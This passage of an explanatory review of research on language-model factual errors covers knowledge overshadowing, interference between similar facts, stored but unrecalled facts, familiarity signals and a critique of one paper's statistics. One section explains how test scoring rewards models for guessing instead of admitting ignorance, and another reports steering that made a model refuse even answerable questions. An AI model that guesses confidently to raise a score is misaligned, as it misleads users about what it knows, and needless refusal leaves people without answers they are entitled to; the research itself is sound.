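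If someone did run the test, a small effect would not be surprising, because extra facts about one subject add only a little noise to a memory that simply sums its stored pairs.

### Can many similar facts bury a rare one?

The best evidence that common statements can cause errors about similar but rarer ones comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on groups of artificial statements made of random tokens. The statements in each group shared most of their tokens, and a short distinguishing part determined which of two answers followed. One answer appeared more often than the other. An English equivalent would be a model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" after seeing many phrases like "Happy New Year" and few like "Happy Groundhog Day". The training data contained no errors, so the models could not have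 copied their mistakes from it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave the common answer where the rare one was right, divided by how often it gave the common answer correctly. This rate followed

R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is the ratio of common statements to rare ones, which ran from 2:1 to 100:1, and α and P₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also rose when the distinguishing part made up a smaller share of the prompt. The researchers then used these trends to predict error rates in existing models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate.

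The experiment resembles the case in which a frequent fact displaces a similar but rarer one, except that many different statements strengthened the common answer, rather than one repeated statement. It is closer to the example in which London displaced Warsaw as the answer for Marie Curie's birthplace because several other people were born in London.

Zhang and colleagues found more of these errors in larger models. A simple shortage of space doesn't explain this, because a larger model has more dimensions in which to keep facts apart and so should have less crosstalk. They suggest that larger models compress their data more efficiently and so generalise more, but get more rare exceptions wrong. This is still interference of a kind, because in Hinton and colleagues' account generalisation and interference are the same process with different consequences. Extra capacity therefore won't necessarily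 fix it.

The right answer often survives in the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's probabilities for the full prompt, X, with those for a version that hides the neglected word, X′, and ranked the answers by

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

This method favours answers that the hidden word makes more likely. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chatbot named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose the word "African" lowers Bengio's probability from 50% to 40% and raises an African researcher's from 1% to 10%. Bengio then scores −0.2 and the African researcher 2.3, so the method picks the African researcher. On an artificial test set, it raised accuracy from 21% to 47% in Llama 2 and from 22% to 50% in Mistral, with no further training.

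### Does accuracy fall as neighbours multiply?

If crosstalk matters for real facts, a model should do worse on subjects with more close neighbours. Ray Barman and colleagues report a large effect of this kind. They asked the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 all 14,267 PopQA questions, and counted the Wikipedia sentences whose vectors from the embedding model BGE-large had a similarity above 0.4.

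| Similar sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100 |
| 50–200 | 25.7 |
| 200–500 | 17.0 |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3 |

The paper calls this "interference in model weights", but the evidence is much weaker than a fall from 100% to 11% suggests. The paper doesn't report how many questions are in each bin, and its text omits the accuracy for the bin from 500 to 1,000. The perfect score in the first bin is suspicious for a small model on a dataset full of obscure subjects. If the model's true accuracy there were 30%, it would get a perfect score on one question 30% of the time, but on ten questions less than once in 100,000 attempts. The first bin therefore holds either very few questions or very unusual ones. Without it, accuracy falls from 26% to 11%, which would still be worth explaining.

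The count of neighbours is also crude. It comes from a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and a separate embedding model, so it doesn't measure Qwen's training data or the overlap between Qwen's own keys. More than 1,000 neighbours is more than a twentieth of the sample. That many sentences can hardly be about people Qwen might mistake for the subject. They more likely share a broad topic, such as films, and questions about who produced a film may be harder than questions about which country a city is in.

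Popularity could distort the result in either direction. If famous subjects have more sentences written about them, the true effect of neighbours would be larger than it looks. But if the crowded topics are the ones full of obscure films and minor politicians, a lack of practice could account for the whole decline. PopQA records how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page, so researchers could compare questions of the same type about equally popular subjects, but Ray Barman and colleagues report no such comparison.

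### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model can fail to recall an obscure fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article, two about where Oasis had played and two about which band had played at the Boardwalk.

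The table compares facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. The recall figures cover only facts that a model had stored, and the models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Popular facts stored (%) | Rare facts stored (%) | Popular facts recalled (%) | Rare facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 94.5 | 84.7 | 63.3 |
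| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 78.7 | 59.2 |

Popularity made far more difference to recall than to storage. Part of that contrast comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test for popular facts and an 85% chance for rare ones, and the tests were independent, it would seem to have stored 99% of the popular facts and 98% of the rare ones, but to recall only 66% and 52%. The scoring would shrink the gap in storage and widen the gap in recall. The tests aren't independent, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the two gaps still aren't directly comparable.

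Other results support the main conclusion without relying on that comparison. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its recall of rare facts rose by 26 points and its recall of popular ones by 16. Across the models built to reason, reasoning let them recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but previously failed to recall, and at most a fifth of those that had failed the storage test. The models also recognised answers they could not produce. GPT-5 scored 74% when it had to name the band and 83% when it had to name the club, but with multiple-choice options it did slightly better on the band.

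Interference can itself cause retrieval to fail. In an overloaded associative memory, the right answer is stronger than most others but weaker than one of them, so recall fails even though the fact is stored. But Calderon and colleagues did not examine which wrong answers the models gave, and competition is only one possible reason for the failures. A rare fact may have appeared in only one article, so that only a prompt resembling that article retrieves it. This would fit the finding that models could not use facts from the biographies until training had stated them in several ways. However, rewording the questions did not significantly change the models' scores, which counts against this explanation.

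The facts also all came from Wikipedia, where even the least-viewed pages cover people and places that somebody thought worth an article. The model may have nothing to retrieve about a local councillor who has no article.

### Guessing when there is nothing to recall

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate text will make mistakes about arbitrary facts even if the text has none. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training.

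Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above one half.

Two models can therefore know the same amount and still make very different numbers of false statements. Suppose each answers 600 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. If one guesses wrongly on 200 of the remaining 400 and the other on 20, the first makes ten times as many false statements. The models differ in their answering policy, meaning how readily they give an answer that may be wrong. That policy depends partly on what their training rewarded.

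*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google trained Gemma 2, a family of small models, partly on examples that encourage refusals, and that Google reported better factual accuracy scores as a result. How facts are stored could still affect how often a model guesses, because a model with many half-learned facts may have more answers available that seem good enough to give.

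When a model guesses, the question itself can supply the content of the guess. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia, a small open model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They looked at its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some heads respond to the subject and bring up facts about it, whether or not those facts answer the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond to the words "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. The right answer gets the highest score because both sets of heads raise it.

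For an obscure place, the heads that respond to the subject would contribute little, so the model should name whichever real country the other heads boost most, and its answer would sound informed. This explanation of failure is inferred from successful recall, because Chughtai and colleagues included only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. If the explanation is right, a model can invent a plausible fact without confusing the subject with anything else.

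### When a name seems familiar

Some models have an internal signal for whether they can recall anything about a name. Ferrando and colleagues found one in Gemma 2. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's overlapping internal vectors into many distinct directions, to look for directions that were active for only one of the two groups.

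One direction responded to known subjects of all four kinds, and another responded to unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the first, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the second. These directions can evidently separate some names that look almost the same.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect answers by adding them to the model's vectors while it processed a question. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by reducing attention to the name, so that less information about the subject reaches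 the answer.

These changes were large, about twice the length of the vectors. They show that a false signal can produce an invented answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example in which the experimenters changed nothing inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends by default to say that it can't answer, and recognising a name suppresses that tendency. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition by other people. It had apparently recognised his name without being able to recall his papers.

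On this account, the risk of invention is highest for people whose names appear often in text that says little about them. A name that is unfamiliar to the model should trigger a refusal, and a famous name comes with facts. For example, thousands of match reports could make a footballer's name familiar without giving the model any practice at recalling his birthplace. The control group in the fair test of fan would also test this, because its names appear often in uninformative sentences. If the account is right, the model should invent more facts about these people than about people whose names rarely appear in its training text.

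Patients who confabulate also give answers that some check should have stopped, but Moscovitch thought that their check fails after retrieval, when they don't notice that what they retrieved doesn't answer the question. Gemma's signal appears at the last token of the name, before the model has retrieved any fact, and affects whether retrieval takes place, so it is more like the feeling that a name is familiar. Schnider's patients also confuse real memories with the present, whereas Gemma had no stored facts about Wilson Brown to confuse.

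Ferrando and colleagues did find something closer to a check on the answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model, a direction associated with uncertainty was generally more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, the direction was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. The model still gave those wrong answers, which makes this a better parallel with the patients, although the activity came before the model had written the answer.

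### What should the wrong answers look like?

The four explanations can all be true of the same model, and even of the same answer. A familiar name may lead the model to attempt an answer, and crosstalk may then determine which answer it gives. Fine-tuning damage is a separate matter, because *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* counts only errors on questions that the model used to get right. The explanations still make different predictions about which people and places the model gets wrong and what the errors contain.

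| Explanation | Subjects most at risk | Content of the wrong answer | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk | Rare subjects with similar, better-known neighbours | The neighbours' answer | Weakening the neighbours' facts |
| Guessing at a fact never learned | Subjects whose facts were rare or absent in training | A common answer to that kind of question | Rewarding "I don't know" |
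| Stored but not retrieved | Subjects whose facts appeared in few settings | No particular prediction | A better cue, or reasoning first |
| False familiarity | Names that appear often with few facts | No particular prediction | Weakening the familiarity signal |

Only crosstalk predicts that the wrong answer will be true of a particular other subject, which a researcher could identify in advance from the overlap between the two subjects' keys. It also predicts that models will give famous people's answers for obscure people more often than the reverse.

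A wrong answer of the right type is not enough to show interference. Ray Barman and colleagues report that in 69% of cases, Qwen gave a wrong answer from the right category, and they attribute this to overlapping facts in the weights. A model that had never learned the fact would also give wrong answers from the right category if it guessed a city when asked for a city.

A model's answer can match a fact about a similar subject without any interference between the two. If a model says that an obscure man called Giovanni Rossi was born in Rome, it may be making a reasonable guess from his name, based on the many Italians in its training data. Birthdays would make a better test, because similar people don't have similar birthdays. Suppose the most similar famous person was born on 9 May, and the model gives that date in 6% of its wrong answers about the obscure person. If it gives 9 May in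 only 1% of its wrong answers about people who most resemble someone else famous, the extra five percentage points are probably crosstalk.

In the small associative memory that Palit and colleagues built, errors favoured the answer of the most similar new fact. Zhang and colleagues counted only errors that gave the common answer, so their results show how often this error occurred but not what share of all errors it made up. Nobody seems to have checked whose birthday a large model gives when it gets a real person's birthday wrong.
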